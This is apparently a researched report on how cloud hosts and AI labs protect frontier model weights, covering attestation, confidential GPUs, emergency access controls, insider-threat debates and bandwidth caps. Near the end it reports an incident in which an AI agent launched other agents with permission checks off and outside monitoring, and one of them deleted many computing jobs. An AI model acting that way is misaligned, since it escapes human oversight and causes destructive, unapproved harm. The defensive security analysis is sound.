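Google and Microsoft are in the same position with their own fleets. Google's management systems write and sign the description of what each server should run, and Google's verifier checks the server against that description. Microsoft's Host Attestation Service applies Microsoft's policy. These systems protect well against a technician who tampers with a server or an intruder who alters its firmware, but they don't give the model provider evidence it can check independently.

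A model provider has more control when it runs the model itself, because a company that rents an EC2 machine builds the image and decides which measurements to accept. Anthropic could do this for Claude Platform on AWS, but on Bedrock, AWS owns the machines and also builds the image and chooses the measurements. Anthropic hasn't said whether it uses attestation this way on any of the three clouds.

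### What a provider would have to check for itself

If Anthropic wanted proof of what a server on another company's cloud was running before the server got the key to Claude's weights, it would first need the serving software in a form it could inspect and hash. Otherwise, it would have to accept the approved values from the host without being able to check them.

It would also need fresh reports on both the accelerators and the main processor, from hardware that the host couldn't impersonate. It would have to keep the key in a service that the host couldn't overrule, under a policy that only Anthropic could change.

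Anthropic could then veto new software. But where the host runs the service, Anthropic would have to review every new version of the host's software, which might delay urgent fixes. Hosts may also not want to show their serving software to a competitor.

A company can send NitroTPM attestation documents to a key service outside AWS, but it has to build the software that checks them. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* shows that the certificates lead back to a root that Amazon controls. AWS also keeps PCR0 and PCR1, the registers for its own early boot code, at constant values so that it can update the code without disrupting customers. The company can therefore check the software it put in the virtual machine, but it has to trust Amazon for the layers underneath, including the hypervisor that signs the document.

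Google offers attestation that depends less on the cloud provider. It calls a machine "software attested" if Google controls both the firmware that takes the first measurement and the virtual TPM that stores it, as with AMD's older SEV. NitroTPM would fall into this group, since it depends on Amazon's hypervisor. With Intel's TDX, a protected part of the processor takes the first measurements, stores them and signs the report. Google says even someone who controlled the hypervisor couldn't forge this report.

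Even with TDX, a provider must still partly trust Google, because Google supplies and signs the virtual machine's firmware. The provider can confirm that the firmware is the version Google signed, but that doesn't prove it is safe.

A Google customer can also choose who checks the report. Google's own service uses reference values and policies that Google maintains, but customers can build their own verifier or use Intel's, which Google Cloud markets as "operator-independent attestation". DigiCert (2026), which issues digital certificates, announced in June that it would vouch for Google Cloud's machines as a neutral party, but it didn't explain who would set the approved values. If Google sets them, DigiCert can confirm only that a machine matches Google's values.

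A provider can check GPUs without relying on the cloud host's verifier. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes both a remote checking service and software that customers can run themselves. Anyone can download the reference values from a public address, according to a wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body. NVIDIA signs those values, so the provider has to trust NVIDIA. Intel treats its own service and NVIDIA's as two independent verifiers, one for the main processor and one for the GPU.

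Apple is the best example of a tenant doing its own checks. In June 2026 it announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for its devices, to Google's servers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its devices trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in the service. The software on any component that could leak users' data must be attested through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a forged report from one vendor shouldn't be enough to pass the check.

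Apple also includes the host's software in what it must verify. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple developed an open-source version of that software for outsiders to inspect. AWS, by contrast, asks customers to take this layer of software on trust.

Apple built the system to protect users' requests, but a model provider could use similar checks to protect weights. It would be a large project. Apple needed help from Google and NVIDIA, and planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Apple also controls the serving software, while Anthropic doesn't control the software that serves the Google-managed version of Claude.

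Azure has tools for a similar approach. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* lists confidential virtual machines, an attestation service and a service that keeps keys in secure hardware. Microsoft runs both services, so a provider that didn't want to rely on Microsoft would need its own verifier and key service. Microsoft also records code and firmware in an append-only ledger, and said in 2025 that customers would be able to run their own ledgers. The ledger can't stop Microsoft from approving a harmful version, but it would make the approval hard to hide from anyone who could read the entries.

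### What happens if the signatures fail

Attestation depends on digital signatures. The security hardware signs its report with a private key, and a verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who could calculate the private key could forge a report with the approved values and their own public key. A key service that accepted the report would then send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights and, under a policy like AWS's, a machine's login credentials.

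On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) doesn't name the algorithms. It says there is no immediate threat to the public and that the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

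The National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive American government systems to move to those standards three days earlier. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) describes a disagreement about this advice. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded that common signatures and key exchanges based on the elliptic curves P-256 and Curve25519 were probably broken or much weaker than believed, partly because the NSA still allowed a larger curve, P-384. Hurst replied that the NSA had already specified P-384 in earlier guidance, so its inclusion is weak evidence of a new attack. That is a good objection, but the public wording doesn't settle the question.

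AWS signs attestation documents for Nitro Enclaves, an isolation product that shares its root certificate with NitroTPM, using P-384. If Valsorda is right, those signatures might be safe for now. But nobody has said publicly which algorithms have the weaknesses, so the effect on any of these attestation systems is unknown.

Some systems would be easier to repair than others. Amazon's root certificate has a lifetime of 30 years, but NitroTPM is virtual, so AWS could probably change how NitroTPM signs through a software update. Changing a signature check fixed in a chip's read-only memory might require new hardware. The version of Caliptra that CHIPS Alliance (2025) released in October 2025 supports ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard, but chips with older designs will stay in data centres for years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027,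 but they can't do the same for the security chips in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's servers.

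## Can confidential GPUs hide the weights from the cloud that owns them?

A confidential GPU can hide the weights from the people who run the host's machines, but not from the software that serves the model. Attestation and key release control which server gets the key to the weights. Once that server decrypts the weights, they are held in GPU memory, where the hypervisor on an ordinary machine may be able to read them. A confidential GPU becomes part of a trusted execution environment and blocks the host from accessing its memory. NVIDIA introduced the feature with its Hopper chips, which include the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations.

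### How the weights reach the GPU

Suppose Anthropic wanted to run a Claude model on eight of these GPUs in another company's data centre. The GPUs can't keep the host out on their own, so the server's main processor needs a matching feature, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The host can then start a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the hypervisor never has.

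Someone also has to switch the GPUs to confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. The virtual machine's GPU driver then agrees on a session key with each GPU, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). Each side sends the other a number derived from a secret, then calculates the same key from its own secret and the number it received. The host carries these messages but can't work out the key from them.

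The host might still substitute a GPU with altered firmware, so the virtual machine checks each one before using it. According to Gu, Stephen and colleagues' *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the GPU supplies a signed report with 64 measurement records, along with certificates that lead back to NVIDIA. A verifier inside the virtual machine asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, then compares the measurements with NVIDIA's approved values. The main processor signs a separate report on the virtual machine. If both reports pass, Anthropic's key service can release the key to the weights.

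The virtual machine now fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its private memory. The GPU can't read that memory, so the virtual machine re-encrypts the weights with the session key and puts them in a "bounce buffer", a staging area that the host can read. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them into its own protected memory. An engineer who inspected the staging area, or tapped the wires between processor and GPU, would see only encrypted data. The encryption uses a new starting value for every message, so identical blocks of weights look different once encrypted. A tag on each message reveals tampering.

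This detour makes loading slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports encrypted transfer speeds of 3.5 and about 10 GB per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 without encryption. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would put 125 GB on each of the eight GPUs. Loading all eight in parallel would take between 12 and 36 seconds instead of less than three. The weights then stay on the GPUs, so this delay occurs only when the server starts.

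The GPU also restricts the host's usual means of controlling it. It blocks the host from most of its control registers and from all direct access to the protected region, which can cover about 90% of its memory. It disables its debugging port and gives the server's remote-management chip only basic health information. Before another customer can use the GPU, it erases the previous customer's data.

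NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters, which can reveal what a program is doing. Anthropic's key service would have to withhold keys from any GPU in that mode.

### Encryption and access blocking, by chip

The weights aren't encrypted while in an H100's memory. Gu and colleagues, of IBM and Ohio State University, report that the chip protects this memory with access controls alone. The memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, and NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the package and probe the connections inside.

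Either method should stop a cloud engineer who has only software access. But an attacker who exploited a flaw in an H100's access controls could read the weights, whereas one who got into encrypted memory would also need the key.

It is less clear whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt the weights in memory. Asad and Grunseid say that the B200 does, but they measured its speed and assumed it was secure. The B200's memory is also inside the package, so NVIDIA's reason for leaving such memory unencrypted would still apply. NVIDIA's release notes do describe encrypted traffic to "external video memory" in a single-GPU Blackwell mode, but that wording suggests a card with separate memory chips, such as the RTX PRO 6000.

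Large models also depend on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same server. Early software for the H100 could put only one GPU in a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode that supports eight Hopper GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

Someone who tapped an unencrypted NVLink would mostly see intermediate results, because each GPU keeps its own share of the weights. This threatens prompts more immediately than weights, but an attacker who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could in principle calculate its weights.

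| Chip | Weights in GPU memory | Path from main processor | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Access-blocked, unencrypted | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Access-blocked, encryption unclear | Encrypted | Encrypted, up to eight GPUs |
| Blackwell with external memory, single-GPU mode | Encrypted on the way to and from memory | Encrypted | None, one GPU only |
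| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protected, method unclear | Protected, according to NVIDIA | Protected across the rack, according to NVIDIA |

### Protecting the model and protecting the prompts

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, helps to set out what a model provider should ask for. It treats the secrecy of the model and the secrecy of users' data as separate goals. A host can meet either one without the other. For example, if customers' encryption ends where their traffic enters the cloud, the host can read every prompt even though it can't read the weights.

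The paper's requirements for protecting prompts and weights are similar, but those for weights are stricter. Only the user and the model should have access to prompts, and letting users verify the software that handles their text is optional. The model's owner, however, must be able to verify that only authorised software receives the weights, and to trace where that software sends them. The system should also resist attempts to reconstruct the model from outside.

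In the first of two designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the accelerator has its own protection. Ideally, only the accelerator could decrypt the weights, and the main processor would pass along data it couldn't read. NVIDIA's scheme is a variant with two protected areas, one on each chip, so software on the main processor handles readable weights before the GPU gets them.

The second design is for accelerators without such features. The host attaches the accelerator to a protected area on the main processor, either by letting only that area communicate with it or by treating the whole virtual machine as protected. The paper describes this bridge as "not airtight" because data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator would also need its own memory isolation and a way to turn off debugging.

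Neither design protects the weights from the serving software. On Bedrock, and in the Google-managed version of Claude, the host runs that software, so a confidential GPU would keep out the host's hypervisor administrators but wouldn't stop a malicious update to it. Confidential GPUs are therefore more useful when the provider runs its own model on the host's machines, as Anthropic does on Azure.

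Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose to solve this with a program whose source code both the cloud provider and the model developer can inspect. Each company would also build the program separately and check that the results match, so that neither could secretly alter it during the build. The program would only load and run models, so it could serve many of them and wouldn't need frequent changes. Expecting few changes may be optimistic for frontier models, whose serving software changes often.

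The cloud's own key service is the most convenient place to keep the key, but it is another weak point because the host controls the machines it runs on and could bypass its rules. An attacker who took over the provider's cloud account could also edit those rules to give themselves access. According to the paper, using such a service breaks the guarantee that the host can't read the weights. A provider could instead run its own key service inside the protected area, or run one elsewhere, which it would have to build securely and connect to over an outside network.

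For the most dangerous models, only the last option meets the standard that the paper takes from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's top two security levels are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. They require protection against physical attacks, audited code, and a key that never leaves the trusted execution environment. Few confidential GPUs could meet the first requirement, since NVIDIA says its GPUs are not meant to protect against sophisticated physical attacks.

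The paper sets out design principles and doesn't describe how anyone hosts Claude. It covers only running a finished model, so an unprotected backup or a copy left over from training could still expose the weights. It also leaves out the links between accelerators, a large omission because frontier models don't fit on one chip.

### How much speed the protection costs

In well-tuned tests, confidential mode usually reduces throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second, by less than 8%. With ordinary software or unsuitable workloads, the reduction can be far larger.

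Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight B200s and Intel's TDX. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in the technology, as does NVIDIA, which published its own tests in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

| Model | GPUs | Requests at once | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s | 32 | Tuned, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
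| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 B200s | 32 | Tuned, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s | 32 | Tuned, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 B200s | 32 | Patched, prompts of about 4,000 tokens | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 B200s | 32 | Patched, prompts of about 32,000 tokens | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 | Patched | Under 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | 64 | Ordinary software | 38.9% |
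| Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server | 4 to 256 | Tuned by NVIDIA | 1.0% to 7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", which is close to its best results. Its largest performance loss came when handling 128 requests at once, with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each.

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from sending it commands. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel, and producing one token for each conversation can take nearly 200 commands. In a synthetic test with 181 commands and eight conversations, confidential mode lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as a single unit, the step took 2.6 milliseconds even in confidential mode.

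The researchers estimate the slowdown by multiplying the number of commands by 12 microseconds. That gives 2.2 milliseconds for the synthetic test, but they measured 3.7, so the formula is better as a lower limit than as a prediction. With eight GPUs in the protected area, they measured a delay of about 31 microseconds per command.

Serving software normally copies each finished token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. Confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy, which explains the large loss with Qwen3-8B. A software change that moves the copying to a separate worker removes nearly all of that loss.

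Encrypting NVLink slows down work that runs on several GPUs, and software can reduce the slowdown but not remove it. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18% and made small messages between GPUs take about four times as long, although someone replying to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum promised that performance wouldn't degrade. The slowdown is greatest while the GPUs process a prompt, when they exchange the most data, so the average slowdown per token is smaller for long answers. Using fewer GPUs also helps. Four B200s produced 94% as much as eight, with about half the slowdown.

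Most of these losses are small enough for a provider to accept, although a 3% loss across 100,000 GPUs equals the output of 3,000. The tests don't show how large the losses would be in a service that spreads one model over many servers.

### Models spread over many machines

A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit on a server with eight B200s, which have about 1,460 GB of usable memory in total, but not on one with eight 80 GB H100s. Even when a model fits on one server, a large service may spread the work over several. One group of servers might process the prompts and another generate the answers, so the first group would have to send the record of each conversation to the second.

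Normally a network card can read this record directly from GPU memory. Confidential mode blocks that because the card is outside the protected area. The record instead has to go from the GPU to the main processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the second GPU, with encryption along the way.

At the encrypted speed of 10 GB per second, a 10 GB record of a long conversation would take about a second to leave the first GPU, and more time to enter the second. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this arrangement. They expect a newer standard called TDISP to let GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly, but the system they tested didn't support it yet.

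NVIDIA's own solution is to protect a larger unit, the whole rack. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the company calls the NVL72 the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment" and intends it for the largest proprietary models. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises speeds close to those without encryption but gives no measurements.

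Claude on Azure runs on GB300 systems, the generation before Vera Rubin. These combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processors, but NVIDIA's 2025 guide to confidential mode requires an Intel or AMD processor. If Vera Rubin is the first system to protect a whole rack, Anthropic presumably can't get the same protection on a GB300 rack, even if Microsoft wants to provide it.

A provider that uses several kinds of chip also has to secure all of them. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 points out that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and argues that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. This is right when the same model runs on all of them, because a thief needs only one copy. Confidential GPUs on Google Cloud would not protect a copy of the same model on a less secure machine elsewhere.

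### Google's and Apple's private AI services

Two large services already run AI models on many protected machines. Their operators promise to protect users' requests, but a host could use similar designs to protect weights.

Google's Private AI Compute handles requests that need a larger Gemini model than a phone or other device can run. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the device sets up an encrypted connection to a server inside an AMD-based trusted execution environment and checks that server's attestation. The server then passes the request over further encrypted connections to the machines that run Gemini on TPUs. Each machine gets the credentials it needs to connect only if its attestation matches Google's approved values.

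For the TPU machines, Google claims "privacy and security properties comparable to a typical TEE". It has removed the command line, so nobody can log in and run a program of their choice, and it says staff can't reach users' data even in an emergency. elsiejang1 says TPUs don't yet support confidential computing. The two claims may not conflict, because Google doesn't say in its document that the TPU itself encrypts its memory or blocks the host. Much of the protection seems to come from removing access to the machine, as on Amazon's Nitro servers.

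Private AI Compute shows that attestation can work across a large service. But Google owns both Gemini and the machines, so it has no reason to hide the weights from itself. Google also sets the approved values and does the checking, so Anthropic would gain little independent evidence if Google ran Claude this way. Google does publish hashes of the service's programs in a ledger, and plans to let outside experts examine the attestation evidence.

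Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud is closer to the case of a model provider that doesn't want to rely on its host, because Apple controls the serving software. It uses NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan chips.

Even so, Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop someone with privileged access to the host. Its ban on privileged access covers everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the serving program. Apple also handles the first part of each request in a separate process, restarts the shared serving software often, and keeps its attested keys in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

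The models on these servers are Apple's, but NVIDIA says Apple and Google built them together using the technology behind Gemini. Apple therefore has less reason to hide the weights from Google than Anthropic or OpenAI would, and its public promises concern users' data. Still, Apple is running its own models on Google's confidential GPUs at a scale far beyond a laboratory test.

### Amazon's case for Nitro

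Google and Microsoft both sell virtual machines whose memory the host can't read, and Google Cloud customers can add confidential GPUs. In June, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced full support for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs in Confidential Space, Google's service for sharing sensitive data and models, and a preview of confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* had earlier announced the general release of ordinary confidential machines with H100s.

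Microsoft's equivalent for the main processor is Azure Confidential VMs, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list alongside Google's service and Amazon's Nitro. A confidential VM protects the weights on the main processor, but not on the GPU unless the GPU is also in confidential mode.

Amazon defines confidential computing differently. In a talk transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Alex Graf and a colleague from AWS described two kinds of isolation: from AWS's operators and from the customer's own operators. Amazon says every Nitro server already provides the first. For the second, customers can use isolated areas called Nitro Enclaves, or build machines that no one can log in to and check them with attestation. According to another talk published under the same title, instance attestation brought enclave-like features to machines with GPUs and other accelerators.

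By this definition, an AWS machine doesn't need a confidential GPU to keep Amazon's staff away from the weights. AWS's approach covers Amazon's own Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, and it avoids the overhead of encrypting every command and transfer. It also doesn't depend on whether a chip's confidential mode supports large groups of GPUs.

The objection is that the model provider has to trust Amazon's hypervisor, which can read the memory and also signs the attestation. With TDX and a confidential GPU, the host can't read the protected memory even if someone takes over its hypervisor, and Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the hardware. This gives much better evidence to a model provider that worries about Amazon itself or about a government that could order Amazon to act.

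But it then has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's part is hard to inspect. Gu and colleagues found that only the driver's core was open source. They had to reconstruct much of the rest from patents, talks and experiments, and could only speculate in places. Amazon has published more about how it runs Nitro than NVIDIA has about how a confidential GPU works internally.

The two approaches can be combined. Apple uses confidential GPUs and also bans privileged access to the host, and AWS sells some machines that encrypt their memory with AMD's SEV-SNP. For frontier weights, the combination would be safer than either method alone, because Nitro's restrictions would make it harder for an employee to attack the hardware protection, which would still help if the hypervisor failed.

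### Whether the clouds use confidential GPUs for Claude, GPT or Grok

Google has come closest to saying so, by promising to add Confidential Compute later for the GPT models it hosts, which implies that the preview started without it. Google didn't say whether the feature would use confidential GPUs, or whether OpenAI would control the key and the approved software.

Amazon says Bedrock uses attestation for the services that handle weights, but this is Nitro's attestation and doesn't establish that the GPUs are in confidential mode. Microsoft and Anthropic don't mention confidential GPUs in their launch announcement or customer guide for Claude on Azure. Any of these companies could have agreed in a private contract to use them. A provider might also prefer not to reveal which copies of the weights are protected this way, since a thief could use that information to identify the ones that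 aren't.

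## Who can get in during an emergency, and who must approve?

Break-glass access is an emergency way into a system that staff normally can't enter. All three cloud companies have rules for approving their engineers' access to sensitive systems. Google and Microsoft can also ask the customer for approval, though often not in an emergency. None of the three publicly offers a model provider the same say over access to the copy of its model that the cloud company runs.

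### One request, from fault to expiry

Microsoft has described publicly how it handles an ordinary request. Suppose a start-up runs its own model on Azure virtual machines, and one machine can no longer read the disk that holds the weights. The start-up opens a support ticket, and a Microsoft engineer first tries the standard tools and the service's diagnostic data.

If those don't help, Microsoft says, the engineer requests extra permissions through a Just-In-Time access service. The service checks how much of the system the request covers, the level of permission it needs and how the engineer has logged in. For some permissions, a second person at Microsoft, such as a support lead, must also approve the request.

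When the engineer needs to see the start-up's data directly, a product called Customer Lockbox sends the start-up a request. An administrator there gets an email, opens the request in Azure's web portal and can read the support ticket to see why Microsoft wants access. The engineer gets access only if the administrator approves the request within four days, and only for the period stated in it.

The second approver matters most for weights, because one dishonest engineer or one stolen login is then not enough to reach them. The time limit helps less, since someone with a fast connection can copy a model out in minutes. Microsoft describes log entries that record when someone created, approved or denied a request and when it expired. The start-up can use them to check who had permission, but not what the engineer did with it.

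### When the customer has no say

Microsoft doesn't ask the customer for approval in an emergency, because four days is too long to wait during a major outage. Its engineers can act without a Lockbox request when they need to restore a service, prevent data loss or corruption, or investigate a security incident. Microsoft calls these "break glass" events and says that they are rare and that most don't require access to customer data.

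Lockbox has two other exceptions. An engineer troubleshooting the network might see a customer's data by accident, and legal demands from outside Microsoft don't trigger a request. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent adviser to Microsoft's customers, still listed all three exceptions in April.

Google offers three products for monitoring or controlling access to customers' data. Access Transparency gives customers a log of what Google's staff did with their data and why. Access Approval requires staff to get the customer's permission before they access the data, and lets the customer revoke that permission later. Key Access Justifications is for customers who manage their own encryption keys. It shows them each request to use a key and the reason for it, and gives them some control over the request. It is potentially the strongest of the three, but it can't protect weights that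 a server has already decrypted.

Google also has an outage exception. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, the system may automatically approve a request during a time-sensitive outage and log it as auto-approved. Google turns this off for customers of two products with stricter rules on data control, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. Google can evidently run at least part of its cloud without the exception.

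Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the cases in which customers get no log entry, and Access Approval has the same gaps. The main ones are:

- The law forbids Google from telling the customer.
- The access doesn't target customer data, as when an engineer looks up the average size of records in a shared database.
- The access comes from Google's standard automated systems, whose code several people have reviewed.

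The exception for automated systems is sensible, because a cloud service's software reads customers' data all the time and a log of every read would be useless. But it also means that if a harmful change to the serving software passed review, the software could copy out weights without creating a log entry.

Access Approval covers Google's virtual machines, storage, TPUs and Vertex AI, according to Google Cloud's *Supported services*. But in September 2025, Google Cloud's *Access Transparency in Vertex AI* excluded models that customers had trained themselves and served with their own software package. A company running its own large model on Vertex AI might well use that setup.

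AWS relies on internal rules instead of customer approval. It says its operators have no technical means to access customer data in some services, such as its key management service and EC2. Bedrock isn't among the examples it lists, but AWS makes the same claim about it elsewhere. For other services, engineers need a hardware security token and short-lived credentials, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person.

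AWS traces every action to a named person. Software on each machine quickly sends logs to a separate system, and an alarm goes off if that software stops. One team controls access and another monitors it, so an administrator who wanted to hide a theft would probably need help from the other team.

AWS says its operations never require it to access a customer's data without the customer's "knowledge and authorization". It doesn't describe a step, like those in Lockbox and Access Approval, in which the customer approves a particular engineer's request. It also doesn't list exceptions for outages or legal orders. It says the design of its closed systems protects data even from "coerced disclosure".

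| | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The customer, if it turns on Access Approval | Microsoft staff for some requests, and the customer if it turns on Lockbox | AWS staff, for sensitive operations |
| What customers can see | What Google's staff did, and why | Requests and decisions | Use of AWS's support roles and some actions on the customer's behalf |
| Services relevant to AI models | Virtual machines, storage, TPUs, most of Vertex AI | Virtual machines, storage, Azure AI Services, Azure OpenAI | Internal rules throughout, with no operator access on EC2 and some other services |
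| Outages | Google may approve automatically, except for some customers | No customer approval | No exception described |
| Legal orders | No log entry or request if the law forbids notice | No Lockbox request | No exception described |

### Does the model provider get the same right?

Google's and Microsoft's products let customers approve access to their own data, but a customer using a hosted model doesn't own its weights. If a bank uses the Google-managed version of Claude and has turned on Access Approval, it gets a request when a Google engineer wants to open its stored files. It shouldn't get one when the engineer wants to open the file that contains Claude's weights, because the product covers content that the bank uploaded. Anthropic probably doesn't get a request either, since Google runs this version as its own service.

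The "OpenAI" entry in Microsoft's list of services covered by Lockbox refers to the Azure service through which customers use GPT models. A bank that uses this service can approve access to its own data, but the entry doesn't give OpenAI the right to approve access to its model weights.

As a cloud customer, Anthropic could turn on Access Approval for the version of Claude it manages on Google Cloud, or Lockbox for any ordinary virtual machines it rents from Microsoft. The usual exceptions would apply. Anthropic hasn't said whether it uses either control.

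One line in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the closest thing to a public answer for models that the host runs. Anthropic introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that might help people make biological or similar weapons. Outside companies that host these models must have security equivalent to Anthropic's, including audit logs, protection against insiders and "access approval controls for model deployments".

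That line doesn't specify who approves. AWS would seem to meet the requirement if an AWS manager had to approve an AWS engineer's request. The line might also refer to approving the release of a new model, not a person's access to an existing one. So Anthropic requires some kind of approval step, but there's no public evidence that Anthropic itself can refuse a request.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had promised to protect weights from corporate espionage teams. He argued that such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get to the machines hosting the weights if a senior executive told it to. He also doubted that Anthropic had access to the data centres' cameras, or to a tamper-proof record of who had physically entered the buildings.

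Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, told Habryka in reply that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, doubted that "thousands of people at our partners" had authorised access to weights. He expected that more people at Anthropic than at its partners had such access. This implies that some people at the cloud companies have authorised access, though he didn't say how many or whether Anthropic approves each of them.

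Much of the argument was about who counts as an "insider". Anthropic doesn't require ASL-3 to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who "can request time-limited access". A cloud engineer who can make a break-glass request fits this definition if cloud staff count as insiders.

Karnofsky thought cloud providers' employees counted as insiders if they had authorised access to the weights. Habryka said everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. Habryka's reading is more natural, because the policy lists "internal employees" as a threat and defines insiders in a footnote to that phrase. Karnofsky conceded that he didn't know why the definition referred to systems that process weights rather than to the weights.

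They also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Karnofsky doubted that executives would agree to one, at least until AI became far more capable. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A company caught stealing from its own customer would lose a great deal. But if executives did want the weights, an approval step run by the host would offer little protection, because they are in charge of the staff who approve access.

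Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of scope in its February 2026 risk report, and again in August. But its 2026 safety policy recommends that companies across the AI industry protect weights from insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### Anthropic's two-person rule

Anthropic has said more about access by its own staff. In May 2025 it described a system in which any employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to authorise it at that moment, and the permission expires automatically.

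In its February 2026 report, Anthropic specified that the second person must be another employee. It also listed several controls that would make a stolen login less useful:

- Staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Only approved devices managed by Anthropic can log in to systems that contain weights.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.
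- Cloud storage rules stop anyone from writing weights to a location outside Anthropic's security perimeter.

The August report lists the same ten controls as February's, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them and didn't say which six. The two-person rule could therefore have exceptions outsiders don't know about. In 2025, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

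The August report also describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and the company's monitoring didn't cover them. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how people noticed. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm it, because it has no record to check. There is no sign that the agents accessed any weights, but requiring human approval is of limited use if an employee's software can act without it.

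The two-person rule binds only Anthropic's own staff, so on Bedrock AWS has to enforce an equivalent.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights. In 2025 it called these limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other controls. They rely on the size of the weights, since copying a terabyte over a slow connection takes a long time.

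One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second copies it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes a little over nine days.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 TB | Most that can leave in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 4,500 GB |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 450 GB |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 45 GB |
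| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.5 GB |

A slow connection also makes time-limited credentials much more useful. Suppose a dishonest engineer gets emergency access for an hour. With a 10-gigabit connection, the engineer could copy the whole model four times. At 10 megabits per second, the engineer would get less than 0.5% of it and would need 222 more sessions to copy the rest. The engineer might instead leave a program running after the session ends, but security staff would have nine days to notice it before it finished copying the model.

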